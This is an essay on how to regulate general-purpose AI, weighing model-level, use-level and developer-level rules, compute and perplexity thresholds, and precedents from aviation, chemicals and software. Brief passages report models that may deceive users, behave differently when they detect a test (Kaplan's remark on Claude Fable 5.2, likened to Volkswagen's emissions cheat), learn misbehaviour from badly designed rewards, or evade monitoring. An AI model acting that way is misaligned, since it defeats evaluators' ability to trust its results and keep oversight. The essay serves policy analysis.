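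The Ada Lovelace Institute gave more weight to who understands the models. Connor Dunlop, who led its work on EU policy, told TechCrunch that small firms may lack the expertise and access to make their applications comply, and that only the developers know the full abilities and shortcomings of their models. The claim about developers is doubtful, because users regularly discover things about a model that its developer missed. The institute itself asked for outside researchers to be allowed to test models. It also wanted independent audits before release, and compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States because both are complex, partly experimental and potentially very harmful.

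Several other groups also distrusted self-regulation. On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others wrote to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that companies writing their own rules may put profit before safety, and that codes of conduct reward companies that take the risk of investing little in them. A developer that skips tests saves money and releases its model sooner than a rival that pays for them. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media's *Data protection authorities call for regulation of basic models* (2023).

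Bareis (2023) reports in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that, two days after Floridi's letter, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that people would regard an AI Act without foundation models as a "historic failure". That is a verdict on the law more than an argument for regulating models. Bareis himself argues for regulating them because the same models would be used in health care, education and credit decisions, and because the governments' plan would leave public agencies and small firms to bear the costs of any faults.

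AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, supported regulation but disliked the Spanish compromise's criteria for choosing targets. It argued that a large model is not necessarily unsafe, and that someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average one. It wanted developers and deployers to share responsibility, each for what they control. It was less concerned with future catastrophes than with present problems, such as the unchecked use of personal data and the treatment of the workers who prepare it.

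The campaign group Control AI polled 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and more than 80% wanted the companies that create models to be legally liable for damage, according to *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023). Liability after an accident is different from testing before release, so the result does not show that the public wanted everything the Future of Life Institute was asking for.

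### A stronger version of the argument

The argument is stronger if the duty does not depend on whether the company charges for access. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to others should have duties concerning the model itself when two conditions are met. First, the model could substantially increase people's ability to cause severe harm, or its faults would spread to many products. Second, the company can find or reduce the problem more effectively than the firms that build products on the model, and the likely benefit justifies the burden.

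How a company supplies its model determines which duties are practical. Two developers whose models are equally good at writing malware can both test for this ability before release. If one sells access through an API, it can also watch for abuse, close accounts and correct the model later. If the other publishes its model's weights, it can't reliably do any of these things, so it has to take more care before release. A company selling a harmless translation model might only need to give its customers accurate documentation.

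This version also answers Mensch's complaint that nobody can regulate an engine without knowing its use. A regulator can ask whether a model can write working malware before anyone knows whether a customer will put it in a hiring tool or a customer-service bot. A duty to test for a few specified dangers does not require the developer to foresee every application. This responds to an objection from Bitkom, the German digital industry association and a supporter of the three governments' plan, that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of the applications built on it.

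Opponents can still argue that models add little to what a criminal could find with a search engine, or that downstream firms can prevent the harm just as well. If either is true, the argument for regulating models is much weaker. Even if neither is true, a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff would have no duties, however dangerous the model was, because the duties begin with supply.

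## The case for regulating the developer

Anthropic keeps its most capable model for its own staff. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on its past models and three it had not released, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the newest of the three scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells.

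Developer-level regulation would cover that model, because the duties apply to the company and everything it does. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out this idea at length, calling it entity-based regulation, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They meant it for the few companies that build the most advanced AI, five to ten in the United States by their count. They would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role.

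### Banks and drugs

American law regulates some industries mainly by product and others mainly by company. Drug rules apply to each drug, because developing one takes years and the process hardly changes. In finance and insurance, where products change quickly, many rules depend on features of the institution, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, while a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory.

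A model behind an API resembles the bank's product, since its developer can change the model, its filters or its security at any time. An open-weight model is more like the drug. The comparison with banks therefore suits companies that sell access better than those that publish their weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about some dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A developer might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign state steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk also depends on the staff, the strategy and the other software involved. Or it might own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons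 and a weaker model that knows about them.

Regulating a model and regulating its developer's conduct overlap more than these examples suggest. Model-level rules typically include a duty to protect the weights from theft, and that duty already covers the company's passwords and guards. But it would not cover the stolen training method, which is not part of any model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject uses as the main target of regulation. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may be the victims. Rules on uses can also apply very widely. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, credit and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

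Regulating the company also avoids having to define when a model is new. Developers adjust their models constantly, and a law that demands a report with each new model has to specify which adjustments count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, the company would report at fixed intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it trains, stores or runs. It would also report major decisions between those intervals, regardless of how it labelled them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and describe options ranging from disclosure, through a compulsory chief risk officer and independent auditors, to licences and constant inspections like those for nuclear power plants.

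Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A developer could try to escape by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law can all treat related companies as one. They add that such an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

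Spending also takes some work to measure. Google, for example, would have to split the cost of a chip or an engineer between AI research and its search engine, but accountants have long experience with this.

### Leicht's objection to the word "product"

The Future of Life Institute defended rules for models by pointing out that developers sell access to them as a product. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, rejects the comparison with products in *AI Is Not A Product*. He argues that product regulation depends on judging whether a particular harm is acceptable, whereas a general model's harms and benefits come from the same abilities. The knowledge and patience that make a model a good tutor for a child also make it a good tutor for a criminal. Each interest group notices the harm in its own field and asks for its own restriction, while few groups have a similar reason to defend the benefits.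 Liability law has the same limitation, since a company can't answer one injured person's claim by showing that it helped a million others.

Leicht adds that product law divides responsibility between the maker and the user. Dividing it becomes difficult when an AI agent works from vague instructions, or for many people at once, and is no longer clearly anyone's tool. Some harms come from many products together. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have revealed it in advance. Product rules also do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

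He would instead aim policy at the inputs: the companies, the computing power, and control over data and models. He accepts that this would mean some harm, including some scams, some lost jobs and some crimes that become easier to commit.

Parts of Leicht's argument go too far. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, so product regulation can weigh benefits against harms, even if liability law mostly does not. Cumulative harms are also a problem for company-level rules. If no single app caused the damage to teenagers, inspecting the companies one at a time might not have revealed it either. His point about internal use, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also make, holds up better. But computing power is also an input, so his argument doesn't settle whether a law should select companies by their budgets or models by the computation that went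 into them.

### How to count training compute

A law on models needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are essentially its weights. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

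Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use, according to 机器之心. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

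Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nothing in the research literature identifies 10^26 operations of training compute as the point where catastrophic risk begins. The sponsors of California's vetoed SB 1047 used that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

### What the count leaves out

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when given more time, but the extra computation takes place after training and so does not add to its training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many larger ones at mathematics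 and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. They also ask why dozens of small models working together should be less dangerous than one large one.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. When legislators first considered thresholds, experts thought pretraining took about 99% of the training operations. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20%. At 20%, the total for the example rises from 3.6 to 4.5 × 10^25, still well below the American threshold.

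The effect on ability can be much larger than that share suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, in OpenAI's own data. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the stages after pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that new laws in several countries assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models. He also cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but that evidence is now out of date because OpenAI's pretraining results improved rapidly in 2026.

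Synthetic data makes it harder to define how much computation went into training a model. Suppose the developer uses an existing model of the same size to write 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Writing them takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would raise the total by a ninth. If the developer keeps only one draft in ten, the writing takes 4 × 10^25 operations and more than doubles the total. Legislators have to decide whether any of this counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that continue to learn while people use them. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so a model could be covered in only one of them. Developers would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

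Training methods keep improving, too. If new methods need only a third of the operations to reach a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 5 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold in the American laws, though it is just as capable. Computing power is also getting cheaper, so more companies can train models above any fixed threshold. A threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering too many ordinary ones.

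A law could name the dangerous abilities instead of counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this because experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may also emerge in the middle of training. Such a law would give developers a reason not to look for these abilities, since finding one would make the law apply to them.

### Most Claude models fall below the American line

Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

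Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever thresholds legislators set in 2025. They were wrong about most Claude models, and this error strengthens their case against such thresholds.

If a law's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are exempt, however capable they are. If the law instead covers every company that has trained at least one such model, Anthropic is covered once it has trained one. It may already have done so, since Kaplan said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement would be consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single training run. Neither kind of law would then cover that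 developer.

The disclosure also showed how little outsiders know. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Kaplan's statement implied that his figure was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Developers usually keep these numbers secret, so a regulator without a right to see them would have to rely on estimates like Sacks's.

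Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, which would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Sacks came close to arguing for regulation by company in October, when he objected that a bill with this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" but said some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

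### Compute as a first filter

Training compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips it has reserved and how long it plans to use them, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Testing for dangerous abilities requires at least a partly trained model and people who know how to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they object to compute because they expect it to track ability less and less well.

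A compute threshold used as a first filter only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Missing a dangerous model, which nobody would then have to test, could be much worse than making the developer of a harmless one pay for a round of tests. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and exempt models that pass their tests from the heavier duties. By this standard, 10^26 operations is too high, and Anthropic's figures are a reason to lower the threshold rather than abolish it.

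Compute still matters as algorithms improve. Nesov guesses that new methods have tripled the efficiency of training. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a model of equal ability would still need 10^26 with them. But legislators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and each reduction would cover more small companies unless the law also exempted those that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, as a possible intermediate step, a rule that would apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and spend more than a certain amount.

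### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

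Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expected further transformative abilities when the logarithm on OpenAI's test reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed an industry standard, not a law, but lawmakers could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers.

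The measure is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number, developers can take it before reinforcement learning begins, and it reflects gains in training efficiency, which a count of operations does not. It could also become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's unreleased November model stood at 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the older one.

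Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general ability, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
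| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's results follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make the loss worse than it needed to be. They could do this without harming the finished product by changing the final phase of pretraining, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) made a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remarking that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. They still thought a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing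 development.

Kaplan feared that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, its small Haiku 5.5 model had a misbehaviour score of 3.19, compared with 2.67 for the much stronger Fable 5.2. He called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable may have been better at detecting that it was being tested.

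Loss is also hard to compare between developers, because it is usually averaged per token and developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that divides it into 1,200 scores 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this distortion, but not the first of Kaplan's objections.

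That objection rules out using loss alone, since a law with that test would have covered GPT-4.5 before o3. Loss could still serve as one of several warnings, as both companies propose. Kaplan would combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to the developer's own research. Testing a single model could not provide that last measure, because it describes the company.

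### Small companies and the need to test

A small company can still have a dangerous model. If a firm spent $50 million adapting an open-weight model to design viruses, it would have no duties under a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for that case. If only a few such firms existed, a second set of company rules might cover them. Because strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the best models. They argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first.

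If a frontier model takes fewer operations than people thought, as Kaplan's figures suggest, more companies may be able to train one, which makes the gap below $1 billion more worrying. But Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore spend billions on research while keeping every training run below 10^26 operations, and a spending trigger would cover it even though a compute threshold would not.

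The other main objection is that someone still has to test the models. A well-run company with careful hiring and a chief risk officer may have a model that writes effective malware, and only a test will show it. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that their scheme would include duties concerning models. Legislators could select companies by their spending and still require them to test every model they train or use. This would add duties on secrets, staff and internal use to the usual model-level duties, but it would not cover small developers.

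Checking a company's conduct also requires access to its internal records. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the relevant figures voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the first of these from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A law could give a public authority the right to see such evidence without the company's consent, but the authority would then have to protect it from theft.

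## Whether other products are regulated before they reach the user

A law that selects developers by their spending would still impose some duties on their models, so it faces the objection from November 2023 that existing law regulates no other product at the level of the model. Few other products contain a model, so the objection is only interesting if it is read more broadly, as a claim that existing law regulates only finished goods and leaves parts, ingredients and general tools alone. Anyone can check that claim against the laws themselves.

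### Aircraft engines

Mensch compared a model to an engine, which he thought nobody could regulate without knowing its use. In aviation, regulators certify the engine separately from the aircraft. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, aircraft, aircraft engines and propellers can each receive a type certificate, which approves the design. *Title 14* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a "product" as any of these three, so an engine counts as a product in its own right even though passengers never buy one.

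An aircraft engine manufacturer has to show that its engine meets the standards in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Part 33*. These list seven "hazardous engine effects", including an uncontrolled fire, debris that breaks out of the engine, poisonous air in the cabin and an engine that the crew cannot shut down. The predicted rate of such effects must be no more than one in 10 million engine flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 twin-engined aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would run its engines for 6 million hours a year, so the limit would allow an average of 0.6 hazardous effects a year across the fleet.

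The standards also include physical tests. For the largest engines, the manufacturer fires a 3.65-kilogram bird, or an approved substitute, at 200 knots into the most vulnerable exposed point of the front blades. An engine that does not meet the bird standards can be certified only for aircraft in which a bird cannot get into the engine.

The FAA's *AC 33.75-1A* gives the ultimate aim as keeping the risk to the aircraft from engine failures acceptably low, so the worst failures must be the rarest. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Engines Original Design Approvals*, applicants must also meet limits on fuel venting, exhaust emissions and noise. Exhaust and noise affect people on the ground regardless of which aircraft carries the engine.

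Aircraft must be certified even when their engines already have been. When the FAA revised its engine rules, Rolls-Royce objected that they treated a simple loss of power as a minor effect, although it could be much worse in an aircraft with only one engine. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) kept the wording. Engine certification considers the engine by itself, and aircraft certification then considers what its failure would do to a particular aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.901-1* explains the rule that requires the designer of a large passenger aircraft to assess the safety of the engines as installed. To connect the two stages, the engine manufacturer states what it has assumed about a typical aircraft. Its installation instructions must identify any safety devices or maintenance checks that its analysis relies on but does not control.

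The EU also regulates engines whose final use is less certain, which matters because Mensch could reply that everyone knows what an aircraft engine is for. Diesel engines that may end up in an excavator, a generator or a combine harvester need emissions approval. Many industrial electric motors, Ng's example of a technology that needs no rules of its own, must meet minimum efficiency standards. In both cases a regulator can measure one property on a test bench without knowing exactly which machine the engine or motor will drive.

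### Drug ingredients and chemicals

The active ingredient of a tablet is the substance that produces the medical effect. In the EU and the United States, the company that makes it must follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors can visit its factory, even if another company makes the tablets. The 2018 recalls of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, show why the rules cover the ingredient's maker. Regulators found a probable carcinogen in the drug and traced it to a Chinese supplier that had changed its manufacturing process. Several companies had made tablets from that supplier's valsartan, and all of them had to recall their tablets.

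A fault in a widely used AI model can spread to many applications in the same way. But regulators know what the drug valsartan is for and can specify how pure it has to be, whereas nobody can specify an equivalent standard for a language model.

Industrial chemicals are closer to a general-purpose input, since one solvent may go into paint, glue and cleaning products. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The company supplies data on the substance's hazards and describes its known uses. It can test whether a solvent burns skin or poisons fish before it knows which brand of paint will contain it. Suppliers then pass this information to the businesses that use the chemical through safety data sheets.

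REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires more data on substances made or imported in larger tonnages. Tonnage is a rough proxy for how many people a substance will reach, much as training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability. Both can miss something dangerous that falls below the threshold. For this reason, the EU can also restrict a hazardous chemical at any tonnage. This suggests that a compute threshold would work better if regulators could also act on particular models below it.

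### Explosives and drug precursors

Drug ingredients and solvents are regulated mainly because they can harm people who use them properly. Explosives precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that criminals can turn into homemade bombs, so the danger comes from deliberate misuse. The hammer comparison implies that the law leaves such misuse to the police.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bans members of the public from acquiring certain substances above set concentrations. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, the limit is 12% by weight. A member state may license individuals to buy it at up to 35%, after considering their need for it, any criminal record, how they would store it and whether a weaker product would do. Businesses can buy stronger solutions for their trade, but the seller must check the customer's identity,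 line of business and intended use, and keep the records for 18 months.

Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, has no concentration limit under the regulation. Sellers must instead report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use or insists on paying with a large amount of cash. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report.

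The EU chooses the measures for each substance by considering how serious the threat is, how much the substance is traded, and whether a lower concentration would make bomb-making much harder while still serving legitimate users. The rules apply to any supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". This supports the earlier conclusion that a danger from misuse does not depend on whether the supplier makes money.

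The rules have had limited success. By 2019 the EU had concluded that the 2013 rules they replaced had helped reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from obtaining the chemicals. In 2024 the European Commission proposed another revision, partly to correct shortcomings found by an evaluation, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. The precedent shows that legislators regulate general inputs because of misuse, but not that they do it well.

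Drug precursors are a second case. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* lists pharmaceuticals, batteries, cosmetics, water treatment and fertilisers among the industries that need them, but the EU still imposes strict conditions on trade in them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) describes a plan to replace the two existing regulations because drug markets have changed. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced that nine more chemicals came under control on 18 September 2026, eight of them linked to four synthetic stimulants.

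These lists need constant updating because criminals can switch to unlisted chemicals. The explosives regulation lets the Commission add substances to the reporting list without a new law, and do so immediately in urgent cases. A law that listed dangerous abilities in AI models would need a similar procedure.

Precursors also expose a tension in the argument against regulating models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, suggests that regulators worried about biological weapons might do better to restrict the necessary materials than to register language models. Wang and colleagues also point to controls on biological materials. Restricting materials may well be the better policy, but it would regulate inputs with many legitimate uses before anyone had misused them, so someone who favours it cannot object to such regulation in principle.

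### Software components

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements that can connect to a device or network, including "software or hardware components being placed on the market separately". A company that sells software for others to build into their products therefore has duties of its own. Its component must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale and be secure in its default settings. The company must also repair vulnerabilities, provide security updates and give its customers the information they need to make their own products comply. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

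The EU covers components because an attacker can enter a network through an unimportant program and move from there to a more important one. The buyer of a finished product may not know which components it contains, so manufacturers must keep a list of at least the main ones.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products already on the market. Rules for the bodies that will assess products have applied since June 2026. The security requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

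The Act largely exempts free and open-source software that its maker does not earn money from. A free component meant for other companies' products is covered only if its original maker earns money from it, for example by using it to sell other services. Organisations that support important free software, such as non-profit foundations, have lighter duties and face no fines.

The explosives regulation makes no such exception for free supply. The difference is reasonable, because a free component with a security flaw usually reaches the public inside a product whose manufacturer has to check it, while a bomb-maker can use a free bottle of concentrated peroxide directly. An open-weight model can reach people both ways, since a downstream developer may build it into a product and check it for errors, but a criminal can also download it directly. Exempting free models from documentation duties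 is therefore easier to defend than exempting them from tests for dangerous abilities.

### Tools the law mostly leaves alone

Opponents of regulating models cite programming languages, web browsers, hammers and general-purpose computers as products that are not regulated before they reach the user. However, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act lists browsers and operating systems as "important" products, which need a stricter assessment than ordinary software. Howard's comparison of a model with a browser will therefore be a weaker argument in Europe once the Act fully applies in December 2027. It will still have some force, because the Act requires a browser to resist attackers but does not require its maker to stop a fraudster from using it.

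Some computer hardware is also regulated before it reaches the user. The United States restricts exports of powerful chips according to their performance, even though the same chip can train a chatbot or simulate the weather. Guha and colleagues describe how Nvidia responded by designing a slower chip that fell just below the performance threshold. They call this a game of cat and mouse, but note that a regulator has to decide whether such a change defeats the rule or achieves its purpose.

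Encryption software is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 American export law classed strong encryption as a munition because hostile governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages. The same software protected bank payments and online shopping, and foreign programmers could write it too. The government relaxed most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. Like encryption software, an AI model is useful to almost everyone and easy to copy once it is public.

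The programming language C and the hammer remain good examples for opponents. A language is a set of rules for writing programs, and it has no supplier who could monitor users or withdraw it. The Cyber Resilience Act could cover a compiler, the program that turns C code into something a computer can run, if a company sells it. But the compiler's maker would only have to keep it secure, not stop people from compiling malware. Hammers must meet general safety law, so the head should not fly off in normal use, but nobody needs a licence to buy one.

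### What separates the two groups

Four features might explain why lawmakers regulate some inputs but not other tools: how severe the harm could be, whether the input has a narrow purpose, whether it can be held to a measurable standard, and whether it can be checked before anyone knows its final use.

| Good | Severity of possible harm | Purpose | Standard | Check before the use is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
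| Aircraft engine | Many deaths | Narrow | Failure rates; bird and ice tests | Yes, assuming a typical aircraft |
| Drug ingredient | Many patients harmed | Narrow | Purity | Yes |
| Industrial chemical | Varies | Broad | Toxicity tests | Yes, for the substance's own hazards |
| Explosives precursor | Many deaths | Broad | Concentration | Yes |
| Software component | Varies | Varies | Known security flaws | Yes, for known flaws |
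| Hammer | Usually one victim at a time | Broad | None for misuse | Only for faults |
| Programming language | Indirect | Broad | None for misuse | No |
| General-purpose AI model | Disputed | Very broad | Tests of particular abilities | In part |

A product clearly doesn't need a narrow purpose to be regulated before it reaches the user, since acetone and sulphuric acid have an enormous range of uses. But a narrow purpose affects what regulators can demand. The FAA can judge an engine's overall safety because it knows what the engine has to do. The EU asks a few limited questions about acetone, such as whether it burns easily and whether someone might be buying it to make a bomb, but nobody certifies it as safe for every purpose.

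Much of the remaining difference comes from how severe the harm can be. Governments tolerate the many small harms hammers cause because controlling every sale would cost far more than the harm it could prevent. A single bomb can kill dozens of people, so it is worthwhile to check sales of a few chemicals that can be used to make one. Whether general-purpose models should be treated like those chemicals depends on their marginal risk, which cannot be determined by comparing them with other goods.

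### How models fare on standards and testing

Guha and colleagues think it is exceptionally difficult to set standards for approving a model without knowing how it will be used. Crash tests work because they imitate common road accidents, but a foundation model is "taskless", so it has no equivalent typical use for a test to imitate. This argument and a similar one by Wang and colleagues are stronger objections to a single certificate of safety than to a test for one specified danger.

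No test of an AI model, even for a specific danger, produces a figure as widely accepted as an engine's failure rate. In 2023 Guha and colleagues found no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk from a model, and two years later Ball and Ramakrishnan found there was still no agreement. A regulator could require developers to run tests and publish the results, but would find it harder to justify a particular pass mark.

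However, the engine figures are less exact than they look. A manufacturer can meet the standard by showing that no individual failure will cause a hazardous effect more than once in 100 million flight hours. Running one engine for that long would take more than 11,000 years. The FAA accepts that absolute proof is impossible at such low probabilities, and lets manufacturers rely on engineering judgement and past experience together with sound design and testing. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, since they replace their models every few months.

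Misuse also makes probabilities harder to estimate. Birds don't learn how to damage an engine, but a person whom a model refuses can rephrase the request hundreds of times. The chance that a model will help a criminal therefore depends on who is trying and how hard, so a test has to include skilled people trying to defeat the safeguards. Regulators of precursors face the same difficulty with determined buyers, and respond by controlling sales as well as the substance.

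A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Kaplan suspected of Claude Fable 5.2. In 2015 American authorities revealed a similar problem with diesel cars, which Volkswagen had fitted with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The EU later added road tests. Guha and colleagues similarly warn that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test of dangerous abilities and so escape registration. Regulators of both engines and models therefore need evidence from ordinary use as well as from the laboratory.

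Checking a model before anyone knows how it will be used is only partly effective, because fine-tuning, new tools and updates can add abilities after release. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply for a licence again. They mention a possible answer from the US Food and Drug Administration, which has begun to let manufacturers of AI medical devices describe future changes in advance, so that the first approval covers them. Describing changes in advance is easier for a device with one medical purpose than for a general-purpose model.

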